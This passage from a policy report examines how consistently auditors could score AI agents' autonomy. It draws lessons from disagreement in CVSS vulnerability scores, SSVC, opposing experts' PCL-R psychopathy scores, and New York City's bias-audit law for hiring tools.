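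The problem is also more serious for audits than for medical reviews. Teams reviewing cannabis trials and surgery need different rules because the treatments raise different problems, but two firms auditing agents under the same statute have no such reason to differ. A regulator could write one set of instructions for all firms and require them to score the same few systems each year without seeing each other's results. When firms disagreed, the regulator could settle the disagreement and add the resulting rule to the shared instructions.

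## Severity scores for software vulnerabilities

The computer-security industry already has a shared rubric whose scores have consequences, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It rates the severity of a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, from 0 to 10. FIRST, an American non-profit, maintains CVSS and publishes a specification, a user guide and worked examples.

An agenticness score might have the same structure as CVSS. In CVSS, analysts judge several properties separately, a formula combines their answers into one number, and some rules depend on whether that number passes a cut-off.

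### From eight answers to one number

Most research on agreement concerns version 3.1, in which an analyst answers eight questions, called metrics. Each answer is a word, and for seven of the metrics that word has a numerical value.

| Metric | What the analyst decides | Answers and their values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | From where someone can attack | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
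| Attack complexity | Whether the attack needs preparation or extra knowledge | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | Whether another person must take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the attack can affect resources beyond the flawed component's authority | Unchanged or changed |
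| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (three metrics) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

Scope has no number of its own, but it determines which version of the formula applies. If scope is unchanged, the calculation, as NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* and Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* give it, is:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

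exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

score = impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10

The result is rounded up to one decimal place. If impact is zero, the score is zero, however easy the attack.

The official specification doesn't explain the constants in its equation, such as 8.22. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) reports that the system's maintainers sorted a set of real vulnerabilities into severity levels and hired mathematicians to find an equation that fitted. For the paper, 12 of the maintainers' experts compared 66 common combinations of answers. The official scores differed from the nearest set of scores consistent with the experts' combined judgements by 0.13 points on average, and by 0.40 at most.

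That is good evidence that the formula reflects its maintainers' opinions. But the experts were given the answers and only compared their severity, so the test does not show whether two analysts examining the same flaw would choose the same answers.

### A pass mark of 4.0

The payment-card industry uses CVSS scores to decide whether systems pass external security scans. Its security standard requires businesses to have an approved vendor scan their internet-facing systems at least once every three months. The PCI Security Standards Council, which publishes the standard, says that a passing external scan generally has no vulnerability scored 4.0 or higher. WithPCI's *11.3.2.1 External vulnerability scans are performed after any significant change as follows* quotes the same threshold from version 4.0.1 of the standard. Young explains in *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS* that companies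 instead follow their own risk rankings for scans inside their networks.

The cut-off does not apply to a few kinds of flaw. Tenable's *PCI DSS compliance* lists some that fail automatically, including SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. According to Qualys' *PCI severity levels*, flaws pass if they only let an attacker take a service offline.

The scheme avoids many disputes between scanning firms by specifying which score to use. According to Praetorian's *PCI ASV CVSS Scoring Engine and Pass/Fail Gate*, a firm uses the version 3.1 score from the US National Vulnerability Database if there is one, then the database's older scores, and calculates its own only as a last resort. Two firms that find the same published flaw should therefore reach the same verdict even if their analysts would have scored it differently.

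This produces consistent results, but they are only as good as the database's scores. It would also be harder with agents, because an official score for the cloud-bill agent's default settings would not apply to customers who change them.

### What divided 196 evaluators

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 active CVSS users, who had used it for an average of 6.5 years. Each person scored four of eight vulnerabilities from short descriptions. The researchers focused on three metrics that experienced evaluators had called contentious: attack vector, user interaction and scope.

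The shares in the next table are approximate. The last column is the chance that two randomly chosen evaluators would give the same answer, calculated from those shares.

| Metric and vulnerability | Most common answer | Share | Chance that two evaluators agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| User interaction, reflected cross-site scripting | Required | 76% | 64% |
| User interaction, stored cross-site scripting | Required | 58% | 51% |
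| Attack vector, Google Chrome | Network | 70% | 58% |
| Attack vector, Adobe Acrobat | Local | 60% | 52% |
| Attack vector, banking app open to interception | Network | 60% | 45% |
| Scope, each of five vulnerabilities | Unchanged | 60% | 52% |

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets malicious code to run on a website that the victim visits. In the reflected kind, the victim has to follow a malicious link. In the stored kind, the code is already on the page and runs when anyone opens it. FIRST's examples count opening the page as user interaction, but many evaluators did not.

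The results for scope are the most worrying. About 60% of evaluators chose "unchanged" for each of the five vulnerabilities, although the correct answer was "changed" for the two cross-site scripting flaws. Evaluators' answers seem to have had little to do with the vulnerability they were scoring, and one evaluator compared asking ten people about scope to tossing a coin ten times.

Inconsistent official guidance was part of the problem with attack vector scores. A malicious PDF can trigger both the Chrome and Acrobat flaws, but FIRST's examples call the Chrome flaw a network attack and the Acrobat flaw a local one. The examples also recommend "network" if a victim could load the file either over a network or from local media. An evaluator who chose "network" for Acrobat could therefore cite official guidance for an answer that counted as wrong.

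Years of experience with CVSS had no measurable effect on how many answers people got right. Neither did FIRST's training course, though very few people had taken it. People who consulted the official documents during their assessments did better, but about 30% of the sample had never read them. A regulator that publishes a handbook for auditors therefore shouldn't assume that they will read it.

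These figures probably overstate disagreement about ordinary vulnerabilities, because Wunder and colleagues looked for cases that divide people. But they excluded metrics that depend heavily on context. Participants left 67 comments about missing context for confidentiality, integrity and availability, compared with 20 for the three metrics studied. Analysts who have to find that context themselves could have more reasons to disagree.

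### One answer that decides the result

Suppose a web shop has built its own customer forum, where anyone with an account can post an image hosted on their own server. When a visitor opens an attacker's post, their browser requests the image and reveals a few details to the attacker. The National Vulnerability Database has no entry for the shop's private software, so the scanning firm must calculate a score itself.

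Two analysts agree on seven of the eight answers. The attack works over a network, has low complexity and needs only an ordinary account. Scope is unchanged, the loss of confidentiality is low, and there is no other harm. They disagree about whether the attack requires user interaction, because the visitor has to open the page but doesn't have to do anything else.

impact = 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41

exploitability, interaction required = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.62 = 2.07

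exploitability, no interaction = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84

The first analyst's total of 3.48 rounds up to 3.5, so the shop passes, while the second analyst's total of 4.25 rounds up to 4.3, so it fails. If evaluators split on this question as they did on stored cross-site scripting, two of them would reach opposite results 49% of the time.

An analyst could also argue that scope is changed, because the flaw is in the forum but the information comes from the visitor's browser. With the formula for changed scope, the four possible scores are:

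| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction required | 3.5 (pass) | 4.1 (fail) |
| No interaction | 4.3 (fail) | 5.0 (fail) |

The shop passes only if the analyst chooses "required" and "unchanged".

A disagreement about confidentiality can have a much larger effect. One flaw in the survey makes a Cisco product reveal its web server's version. This does no damage by itself, but it helps an attacker look up known weaknesses. The official score is 5.3, based on a low loss of confidentiality. An evaluator who considers the version number harmless and rates that loss as "none" gets an impact of zero and therefore a score of 0.0. About 9% of evaluators in the survey rated the flaw's severity as "none".

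### The same evaluators, nine months later

Wunder and colleagues also asked people to score two of the same vulnerabilities again nine months later. Of the 59 who took part, 68% changed the severity class (none, low, medium, high or critical) of at least one.

| Vulnerability | Same class | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Disclosure of server version | 21 | 5 | 6 |
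| Adobe Acrobat | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing protection on a session cookie | 12 | 8 | 7 |

The 68% figure is the share of people who changed at least one of their two ratings. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 changed, or 43%. Ratings rose about as often as they fell, so people had not simply become stricter or more lenient. Individual answers may have changed more often than ratings did, since a different answer can leave the severity class the same.

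The researchers chose vulnerabilities that were likely to produce inconsistency, so 43% is probably higher than the rate for an average vulnerability. Some evaluators may also have changed their answers because they had since learned the correct ones. Still, they were all working evaluators, and they read the same short descriptions both times.

This kind of inconsistency limits how often assessors can agree with each other. Suppose an assessor who scored the same borderline agent on many different days would place it above the cut-off 80% of the time. Any two of those judgements would match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and so would the judgements of two assessors who both behaved this way. If assessors have different habits, they agree with each other less often, on average, than they agree with themselves. So if evaluators give a vulnerability the same class only 57% of the time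 when they rescore it, they can't be expected to agree with each other more often than that.

Repeat scoring also helps show which remedy is needed. If one assessor always gives the cloud-bill agent a 2 for persistence and another always gives it a 3, they read the rubric consistently but differently, and a calibration session could settle which reading is right. If each gives a 2 in January and a 3 in October, neither has a stable reading to reconcile. The rubric may be too vague or the evidence too thin, and the regulator would need to fix that or average several scores.

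Neither the AutoGen pilot nor CSET's survey had people score the same system twice, so neither can separate these two causes. An audit regulator could cheaply test whether assessors repeat their own scores by giving them an old case again after several months, with the names changed.

### SSVC, a decision tree without a score

Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019) at Carnegie Mellon University designed the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), described in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, as an alternative to CVSS that avoids some of its problems. Instead of assigning a numerical score, an analyst follows a decision tree to a recommended action, such as fixing the flaw immediately or at the next scheduled update. Suppliers, who write the fix, and deployers, who install it, use separate trees.

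SSVC can rank flaws very differently from CVSS. In a pilot by SSVC's developers, one flaw could let an attacker make an insulin pump deliver a dose, and another exposed a company's financial database to any logged-in user. The pump flaw scored 5.3 on CVSS and the database flaw scored 8.8. The SSVC recommendation was to fix the pump outside the normal schedule but leave the database until the next scheduled update.

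CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees* reports the pilot, in which six analysts assessed nine vulnerabilities from both a supplier's and a deployer's point of view. All six received the same information sheet about each vulnerability and the organisation affected, so differences in research could not cause disagreement.

| Question or result | Fleiss' kappa | Largest gap between two analysts |
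|---|---|---|
| Exploitation: is anyone exploiting the flaw, or is there a published method? | 0.81 | 1 step of 2 |
| Technical impact: does the attacker gain partial or total control? | 0.68 | 1 of 1 |
| Exposure: how accessible is the system to attackers? | 0.48 | 1 of 2 |
| Portfolio value: how valuable is the product to its supplier? | 0.26 | 1 of 1 |
| Mission impact: how badly would the organisation's work suffer? | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
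| Safety impact: how much physical harm could result? | 0.12 | 2 of 4 |
| **Recommended action, supplier** | 0.23 | 1 of 3 |
| **Recommended action, deployer** | 0.30 | 2 of 3 |

The analysts agreed most on exploitation, which they could mostly answer from a fact on the sheet. They agreed least on mission and safety impact, which required them to imagine consequences. Part of that gap comes from the statistic, because the two impact questions had five possible answers and Fleiss' kappa counts near misses as full disagreement. But agreement on the recommended action, which an organisation would act on, was only "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale.

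Even these results may be too favourable, because five of the six analysts had written the system. The analysts also met to discuss their differences before calculating agreement, and could amend their answers, so the kappas may reflect amended answers.

CERT/CC made about ten changes after the pilot. It replaced the question about portfolio value, clarified several definitions, and moved exploitation to the start of the tree because it is easier to verify. The changes seem sensible, and the last follows the principle of putting factual questions first. But CERT/CC did not repeat the test, so their effect on agreement is unknown.

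CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, now has its own version of the tree, with four decision points and four priority labels, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025). A later test, *Prompting the Priorities* (2025), had language models instead of people answer SSVC's questions. Only one model's recommendations reached "fair" agreement with the reference answers on a weighted kappa, and all the models tended to overstate the risk. No published test appears to have had independent human analysts use the revised tree, or to have compared agreement under SSVC and CVSS on the same flaws.

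### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST released CVSS 4.0 in November 2023, and it addresses two of the disputes in Wunder and colleagues' survey. User interaction now has three answers, "none", "passive" and "active", as Sophos explains. A visitor who merely opens a page would seem to fit "passive". Instead of judging scope, analysts now rate the harm to the vulnerable system and the harm to other systems separately. Version 4.0 also replaces the formula with a lookup table, according to Radical Notion's *How is a CVSS score calculated?*

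These changes may well improve agreement, especially the removal of scope. But with a third answer, scorers can also disagree about whether to choose "passive" or "active". There appears to be no published study in which people scored the same flaws under both versions, so it is unclear whether agreement has improved.

The closest evidence comes from *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), which studied threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. The study used the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which combines the 11 base metrics of CVSS 4.0 with ten factors specific to agents. Eight raters practised on two examples, then each rated 15 of 25 threats. The researchers calculated scores from the raters' answers and sorted the scores into severity bands.

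Pairs of raters reached the same band 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80, but its confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98 because there were only 25 threats. Gwet's AC2, a weighted version of AC1, was 0.98.

This is much better than the other results for vulnerability scoring, and encouraging for anyone who wants to combine many judgements about agents. It doesn't show that version 4.0 is more consistent than 3.1, because nobody in the study used 3.1. Aviv and colleagues also fixed the architecture that raters had to consider for each threat, which removed one likely source of disagreement. They report agreement only on the bands, not on the 21 separate answers, so raters could have disagreed about many of those answers and still landed in the same wide band.

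### Combining properties into one agenticness score

A total can make assessors look more or less consistent than their separate judgements. Suppose two assessors score three properties from 1 to 3. On each property they agree for 80% of systems, and otherwise differ by one point, in either direction equally often. If their disagreements are independent, they give identical scores on all three properties for 51% of systems and the same total for 56%. The difference comes from systems where one assessor is higher on one property and lower on another, so the two disagreements cancel out in the total. With five properties, they would reach the same total for only 43% of systems.

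When a score is near a cut-off, disagreement about any one property can decide the result. Adding a vague property to a rubric can therefore make the result less predictable, even if assessors agree well on all the others. CVSS's scope metric made the web shop's result less predictable in this way.

CVSS multiplies scores to calculate exploitability, so the effect of a disagreement about one answer depends on the other answers. In the forum example, the disagreement about user interaction changes the exploitability score by 0.77 points. If the attacker needed physical access, the same disagreement would change it by 0.18. A simple sum would be easier for a company to check, and a one-point disagreement would always change the total by one point.

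Assessors who can see the total may also choose their answers to reach the total they want. One evaluator in Wunder and colleagues' survey thought a flaw deserved a low score, and admitted arbitrarily choosing "physical" as the attack vector to get one. An auditor who feels the cloud-bill agent shouldn't need an annual audit could similarly lower its persistence score from 3 to 2. Aviv and colleagues guarded against this by having raters answer only the individual questions. A regulator could do the same and calculate the total itself, although if the total is a simple sum, auditors would soon learn to work it out themselves.

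A regulator could also avoid using a total score and attach each duty to the property that makes it necessary. For example, a high score for directness might require human approval of large changes, while a high score for persistence might require a limit on how long the agent runs unattended. A dispute about persistence would then affect only the time limit. The drawback is that the regulator would need evidence that assessors agree near each of several cut-offs instead of just one.

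## Psychopathy scores given by opposing experts in court

Auditors may lean towards the score that suits whoever hired them, even if they don't mean to. Some of the best evidence on this comes from American courts, where psychologists on opposing sides score the same person with the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R).

The psychologist Robert Hare developed the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised for research. *Field Inter-Rater Reliability of the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised* (Ismail and Looman, 2018) describes how an assessor reads a person's records, conducts an interview, and compares the person with the manual's descriptions of 20 items. The assessor scores each item 0 if it is absent, 1 if it applies in some respects, and 2 if it is present. The total runs from 0 to 40, and the customary cut-off for psychopathy is 30.

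Assessors score some items, such as the variety of a person's crimes, largely from records. They have to infer dispositions, such as lack of remorse, from what the person has said and done. Goal persistence also has to be inferred. An auditor can read in a log that the cloud-bill agent retried a cancellation three times, but has to infer whether it was still pursuing the goal.

Courts and prison authorities use the total in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Texas law requires an assessment of psychopathy before the state can commit someone as a sexually violent predator. Such commitment laws let a state keep control of offenders it considers dangerous after their sentences end, often by confining them for treatment.

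### From research to the courtroom

In research, trained raters agree closely. Ismail and Looman report that the checklist's manual gives an intraclass correlation of 0.87 for the total score. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that two experts in research settings score the same person within two points of each other 92% of the time.

In a 2008 study, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues looked for the same agreement in real cases. They reviewed all 43 civil-commitment trials that Texas had held since 2000 and found 23 in which an expert for each side had scored the offender. The intraclass correlation was 0.39. State experts gave an average total of 25.9, and defence experts gave 18.0. The state's expert scored the offender more than six points higher than the defence's expert in 14 of the 23 cases, while the reverse never happened.

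The two sides agreed more about which offenders should score higher than about the exact scores. The published averages and standard deviations imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.6 if we ignore the constant gap between the sides. That gap therefore explains much, but not all, of the poor agreement.

Agreement was worse still at the cut-off score of 30. State experts gave nine of the 23 offenders a score of 30 or more. Defence experts gave only one of those nine, and none of the other 14, a score that high. Raw agreement was 65%, and kappa was 0.13.

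These 23 cases may not be typical. In another 19 trials, only the state's expert reported a score, perhaps because the defence's expert would have given a similar one. Murrie and colleagues recalculated their results as if the two sides had agreed perfectly in all 19. The average gap was still 4.3 points, and the intraclass correlation rose only to 0.53.

A harder problem is that lawyers choose their experts. A defence lawyer can consult several psychologists and call only the one who gives the lowest score, so the gap could appear even if no expert changed a score to please a client.

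### An experiment with a false client

In 2013, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues separated these explanations with an experiment, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on two risk-assessment tools if they returned to score case files for $100 each. Pacific Standard reports that 118 experts from 15 states signed up and 108 came back three weeks later.

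Each expert then had a 15-minute meeting with a retired lawyer who claimed to be working on a large legal case. He told half of them he was with the prosecution and half he was with the defence. As a prosecutor, he stressed that the offenders brought to trial were more likely than others to reoffend. As a defence lawyer, he stressed that not every sex offender is a high risk. All the experts then scored the same three files, and some scored a fourth, about a man very low in psychopathy. Only four experts guessed that the case was invented.

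On each of the three main files, experts who believed they worked for the prosecution gave PCL-R totals that were on average about three points higher than those from experts who believed they worked for the defence. The largest effect size was d = 0.85, which means the average prosecution expert would score an offender higher than about 80% of defence experts would.

The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if each pair had met in court. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation would produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. That figure may be too low, because the manual's standard error for a single score is up to three points. Since both scores contain error, a six-point gap in one direction could occur in about 8% of pairs. The observed 29% is still more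 than three times that rate.

Lawyers' choice of experts can't explain this result, because the researchers decided which side each expert worked for. The result doesn't show that every expert was biased, as UVA Health also notes in its account of the study, or how large the effect is in real cases. Experts in real cases spend far more than 15 minutes with the lawyers who hire them, which could make the effect larger. But they also interview the offender and expect cross-examination, which might make them more careful.

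The experts' experience, specialty and attitudes towards sex offenders did not predict who would be biased. When the researchers sent them the results, experts in public service suspected private practitioners of bias, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected experienced experts. This is a reason to doubt that regulators can learn much from auditors' signed statements of independence, since auditors can sign them honestly and still be biased.

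### Factual and inferential items

The experts in the experiment also scored the offenders on the Static-99R, an actuarial tool that adds up fixed points for risk factors, mostly facts such as age and earlier convictions. These scores depended less on which side the experts believed had hired them. RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), a blog post about the experiment, reports that the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four files. Even so, Pacific Standard reports that in 18% to 20% of pairs, the prosecution's score was more than two standard errors higher than the defense's.

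The tools rank in the same order in real cases. *Rater (dis)agreement on risk assessment measures in sexually violent predator proceedings* (2009), by Meeks, Turner, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, compared opposing experts' scores on three tools. *Reliability of risk assessment measures used in sexually violent predator proceedings*, by Miller, Kimonis and colleagues, compared scores on the same three tools in Florida, where the experts worked for a state agency rather than for opposing sides.

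| Tool | Opposing experts | Experts for one agency, Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Static-99 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| MnSOST-R, another actuarial tool | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| PCL-R | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Agreement was higher in Florida on every tool, but the offenders and experts were different, so working for opposing sides may not explain the whole difference. The Static-99's advantage over the PCL-R is similar in both columns, which suggests that factual items help assessors agree whether or not they work for opposing sides.

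The pattern also appears within the PCL-R. Ismail and Looman list the manual's intraclass correlation for each item, which is 0.82 for the variety of a person's crimes and 0.74 for juvenile delinquency, but 0.47 for pathological lying and 0.41 for failure to accept responsibility.

In the manual, 16 of the 20 items have a correlation of 0.62 or lower, yet the total reaches 0.87, probably because errors on separate items partly cancel out. Errors would have much less chance to cancel in a total based on only three properties of an agent. Errors from allegiance don't cancel, because they all favor the same side. An expert who gives the prosecution the benefit of the doubt on three items raises the total by three points, the average gap in the experiment.

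Ismail and Looman describe how an assessor can apply an inferential item too loosely. One assessor gave a man a 2 for pathological lying because he had lied about his offences to avoid arrest. When challenged, she said the manual's profile of a pathological liar was "just an example". The manual's descriptions are prototypes, and the assessor is supposed to compare the whole person with them. An auditor scoring an AI agent could make the same mistake by giving it a 3 for persistence because it once retried a failed payment.

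Even when a scale's items are factual, experts still choose how to report the score. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* surveyed 109 experts about this choice. Defence experts more often favoured reporting the share of similar offenders who reoffend within five years, while prosecution experts more often favoured the ten-year share, which is higher. Two experts could therefore agree on every item and still give a jury different impressions of the risk.

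### Agreement without opposing sides

Some field studies have found agreement as high as in research studies. Ismail and Looman examined 178 sex offenders in Canadian federal custody. Staff at an intake unit scored each man, and staff at a treatment centre scored him again, typically about two years later. The intraclass correlation was 0.90. One set of scores averaged half a point higher than the other, and 78% of pairs were within three points of each other.

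These assessors had no client to please, and the same group had trained those at both institutions. They scored with the manual at hand and typically consulted a colleague who knew the offender. At the treatment centre, the colleague asked for evidence for and against each trait. Ismail and Looman credit these practices for the result. But the second assessor could sometimes see the first one's score, which may have inflated their agreement.

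Agreement was also weaker among the 96 men who scored 25 or higher at intake, for whom a cut-off of 30 matters most. Their intraclass correlation was 0.63. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because the correlation tends to be lower when scores are more alike. In an earlier study of high scorers by Edens, Boccaccini and Johnson, the correlation was 0.42 for the total score and 0.16 for the items about personality and emotion.

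The next table compares these results with others. Dåderman and Hellström (2018), in *Interrater Reliability of Psychopathy Checklist–Revised*, studied patients undergoing forensic psychiatric evaluation. The Belgian result comes from Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges*. The result for two state experts comes from *Do PCL-R Scores from State or Defense Experts Best Predict Future Misconduct*, which also covers opposing experts.

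| Who scored the same people | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Staff at two Canadian federal institutions | 0.90 |
| Assessors in forensic psychiatric evaluations | 0.89 |
| Experts for an independent authority, Swedish life prisoners | 0.70 |
| Experts for a state agency, Florida | 0.60 |
| Prison and hospital assessors, Belgium | 0.42 |
| Two state experts, Texas | 0.40 |
| Opposing experts, Texas | 0.39 to 0.52 |

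Opposing experts in Texas agreed with each other no less than two experts who both worked for the state. The state pairs scored only 32 offenders, so their agreement of 0.40 is an imprecise estimate, but a review of Canadian criminal trials also found poor agreement between experts on the same side. Much of the disagreement in court must therefore have causes other than experts working for opposing sides.

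One cause is that some assessors consistently score higher than others, whoever hires them. Palo Alto University describes a study of 558 Texas offenders in which differences between evaluators accounted for about 32% of the variation in total scores. Rufino and colleagues tried to separate these individual habits from allegiance to the side that hired the expert by having two independent raters rescore 44 offenders from their files. Ismail and Looman report that they attributed 28% of the variation in the experts' scores to allegiance and 34% to individual habits.

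The independent raters agreed almost perfectly with each other (0.95), but poorly with both the state's experts (0.29) and the defence's (0.14). The independent scores are not necessarily correct, because those raters never interviewed anyone. They may also resemble the Cochrane teams that agreed among themselves but not with outsiders.

### Training and credentials

Some evidence suggests that training narrows the differences between evaluators. Fourteen evaluators scored the 558 Texas offenders, and Palo Alto University's *Evaluator Differences in PCL-R Scores Suggest Need for Training* reports less sign of individual differences among the 11 who had completed a PCL-R workshop. However, evaluators were not randomly assigned to the workshop, and leaving out three of 14 people could change such a result by chance. In *Research and Clinical Scoring of the Psychopathy Checklist Can Show Good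 Agreement*, Harris, Rice and Cormier (2013) compared trained clinicians with a very experienced researcher on 58 offenders and concluded that clinical and research scores can agree well.

Training isn't enough to make raters agree. The experts in the 2013 experiment had all attended the researchers' own workshop three weeks earlier. Dåderman and Hellström cite a study in which 22 newly trained raters scored four videotaped cases. Differences between the people on the tapes accounted for only 38% of the variation in scores.

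Ismail and Looman suggest that the justice system require credentials or training, but acknowledge that this is hard when each side picks its own expert. Texas already required the psychologists it contracted to show that they had been trained on the PCL-R, and some of the experts in the 2008 study were board-certified in forensic psychology. A register of qualified AI auditors, such as California's, could exclude people who don't know the rubric, but these results give little reason to expect that the remaining auditors would agree.

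Closer agreement may not mean better scores. Palo Alto University's overview describes a comparison of trained graduate students, who worked from files, with licensed clinicians, who also conducted interviews. The clinicians' scores varied more but predicted future violence better. The clinicians may have noticed things in the interviews that weren't in the files.

### The dispute over death-penalty cases

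In 2020, experts openly disputed the checklist's use in capital sentencing. Evaluators had used PCL-R scores to predict whether a defendant would be violent in prison, which a jury may consider when it chooses between death and imprisonment. In the *Statement of Concerned Experts on the Use of the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised* (2020), DeMatteo and 12 colleagues concluded that the checklist "cannot and should not" support such high-stakes decisions because it can't predict serious violence in prison precisely enough.

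They argued mainly that scores are not reliable enough in the field and that even a correct score predicts little. Palo Alto University's *What not to use in assessing risk for institutional violence* quotes the statement's figures from a large meta-analysis, in which the correlation between PCL scores and physical violence in institutions was 0.17. Tools for assessing the risk of violence typically reach 0.30 to 0.35.

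Olver, Stockdale and colleagues, including the checklist's creator, Hare, defended it in *Reliability and validity of the psychopathy checklist-revised in the assessment of risk* (2020). They accepted that unqualified evaluators and misuse were problems, but they disputed the statement's evidence on reliability and prediction and presented new analyses. They also objected that the criticism extended beyond capital cases to violence in institutions generally. DeMatteo and colleagues replied in *Death Is Different* (2020) and maintained their conclusion about capital sentencing. Hare, Olver and others responded in *The PCL-R and Capital Sentencing*.

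Field studies of the checklist's reliability report values from about 0.4 to 0.9, so both sides can cite sound studies. DeMatteo and others have argued that reliability is a property of scores obtained in a particular context, not of the test itself. This view fits the evidence better than calling the checklist reliable or unreliable in general. A regulator would likewise need to test its rubric with the auditors, evidence and incentives of real audits, because good agreement among the rubric's designers would be little evidence that auditors would agree.

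The *Jones Petition Cert Appendix* (2021), which supported a petition to the US Supreme Court in a Texas death-penalty case, included the statement as an exhibit.

### When only one side hires the assessor

Like these experts, auditors of AI systems would have to infer a disposition from incomplete evidence, and someone with an interest in the score would often pay them. A developer risks costs and delay rather than imprisonment, but one with a product to launch could still care a great deal about whether its total is 6 or 7.

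The Illinois Act forbids developers from making an auditor's payment depend on the result. The experiment suggests that this isn't enough to prevent bias, because its experts earned a flat fee for each file and still favoured the side they thought had hired them.

In court, an expert's allegiance is visible because the other side calls its own expert. Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses and pays the only auditor. If every auditor scored systems two points too low to suit the client, a test comparing developer-paid auditors could still find excellent agreement. To detect this bias, a regulator would have to assign some systems to auditors it pays itself and compare the two groups' average scores.

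It could also prevent some of the bias by choosing the auditor or concealing who pays. Ismail and Looman similarly suggest that courts hire independent organisations to assess offenders. The Florida result of 0.60 shows how much disagreement may remain after that.

### Rerunning an agent

Assessors of AI systems have one advantage over psychologists, which is that they can often restore an agent to an earlier state and repeat the same test. The agent's answers can vary between runs, but assessors can count how often each behaviour occurs. Psychologists can't interview an offender twice under the same conditions, because the offender remembers the first interview, months may have passed, and a different interviewer may draw out different answers.

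Giving auditors the same evidence would not be enough by itself to make them agree. All the experts in the 2013 experiment read the same files, and their scores still differed by side. Reruns would help mainly by letting auditors replace an item that requires inference with a factual one. Instead of judging whether an agent is persistent, which resembles the PCL-R's question about remorse, they could count how often it returns to its goal after a refusal, which is closer to counting earlier convictions.

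This works less well for behaviour that takes months to appear, or depends on a customer's live data and outside services that have since changed. Assessors could still favour a client by choosing which runs to report, just as experts choose between five-year and ten-year figures. The developer's auditor might test the cloud-bill agent for an afternoon with its approval step on, while the regulator's auditor might test it for a week with the step off. The regulator would therefore have to specify the settings, the length of the test and the figure to report before anyone ran the agent.

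## Two reviews of the same employers under New York City's hiring-tool law

City and state officials in New York have reviewed the same 32 companies for compliance with the city's law on hiring software. City staff found one instance of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential ones. Neither group was scoring autonomy, but the law's scope depends on a judgement much like directness of impact.

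### What the law requires

Local Law 144 of 2021 applies to employers and employment agencies that use software to help choose among job applicants or candidates for promotion. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes New York City as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

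Much of the audit is arithmetic. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) tells auditors to calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. They then compare each group with the one selected most often:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

In the rule's example, the tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.98. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, says the law doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, though other discrimination laws still apply.

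### A scope test about directness

The law covers a tool only if its output "is used to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", in the statutory wording that *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) quotes. On an ordinary reading, this could include a score that a recruiter weighs equally with an interview. DCWP's rule narrowed the phrase to three situations:

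- the employer relies solely on the tool's output
- the output counts for more than any other criterion
- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's decision.

All three concern how much human judgement comes between the tool's output and what happens to the applicant, so anyone who applies the test is judging directness of impact. The rule is more demanding than the scale for the cloud-bill agent, which depends only on whether an employee makes or approves each change. An employer whose recruiter clicks "reject" herself still relies solely on the tool if she always follows the score and considers nothing else.

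The test also applies to each deployment, not to the software itself. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers can use identical models and have different duties because one gives the score more weight. Screening also counts as an employment decision, so a tool that cuts 1,000 applicants to 50 can fall under the law even if managers interview all 50 and make the final choice.

Assessors could easily disagree about the second situation. Suppose an employer bases 40% of its decision on the tool's score, 30% on an interview and 30% on references. The score is the heaviest criterion, so the law applies. If the employer merges the interview and references into one "human assessment" worth 60%, the score is no longer the heaviest, although hiring works as before. Two assessors who agreed on every fact could therefore reach opposite results by dividing up the criteria differently.

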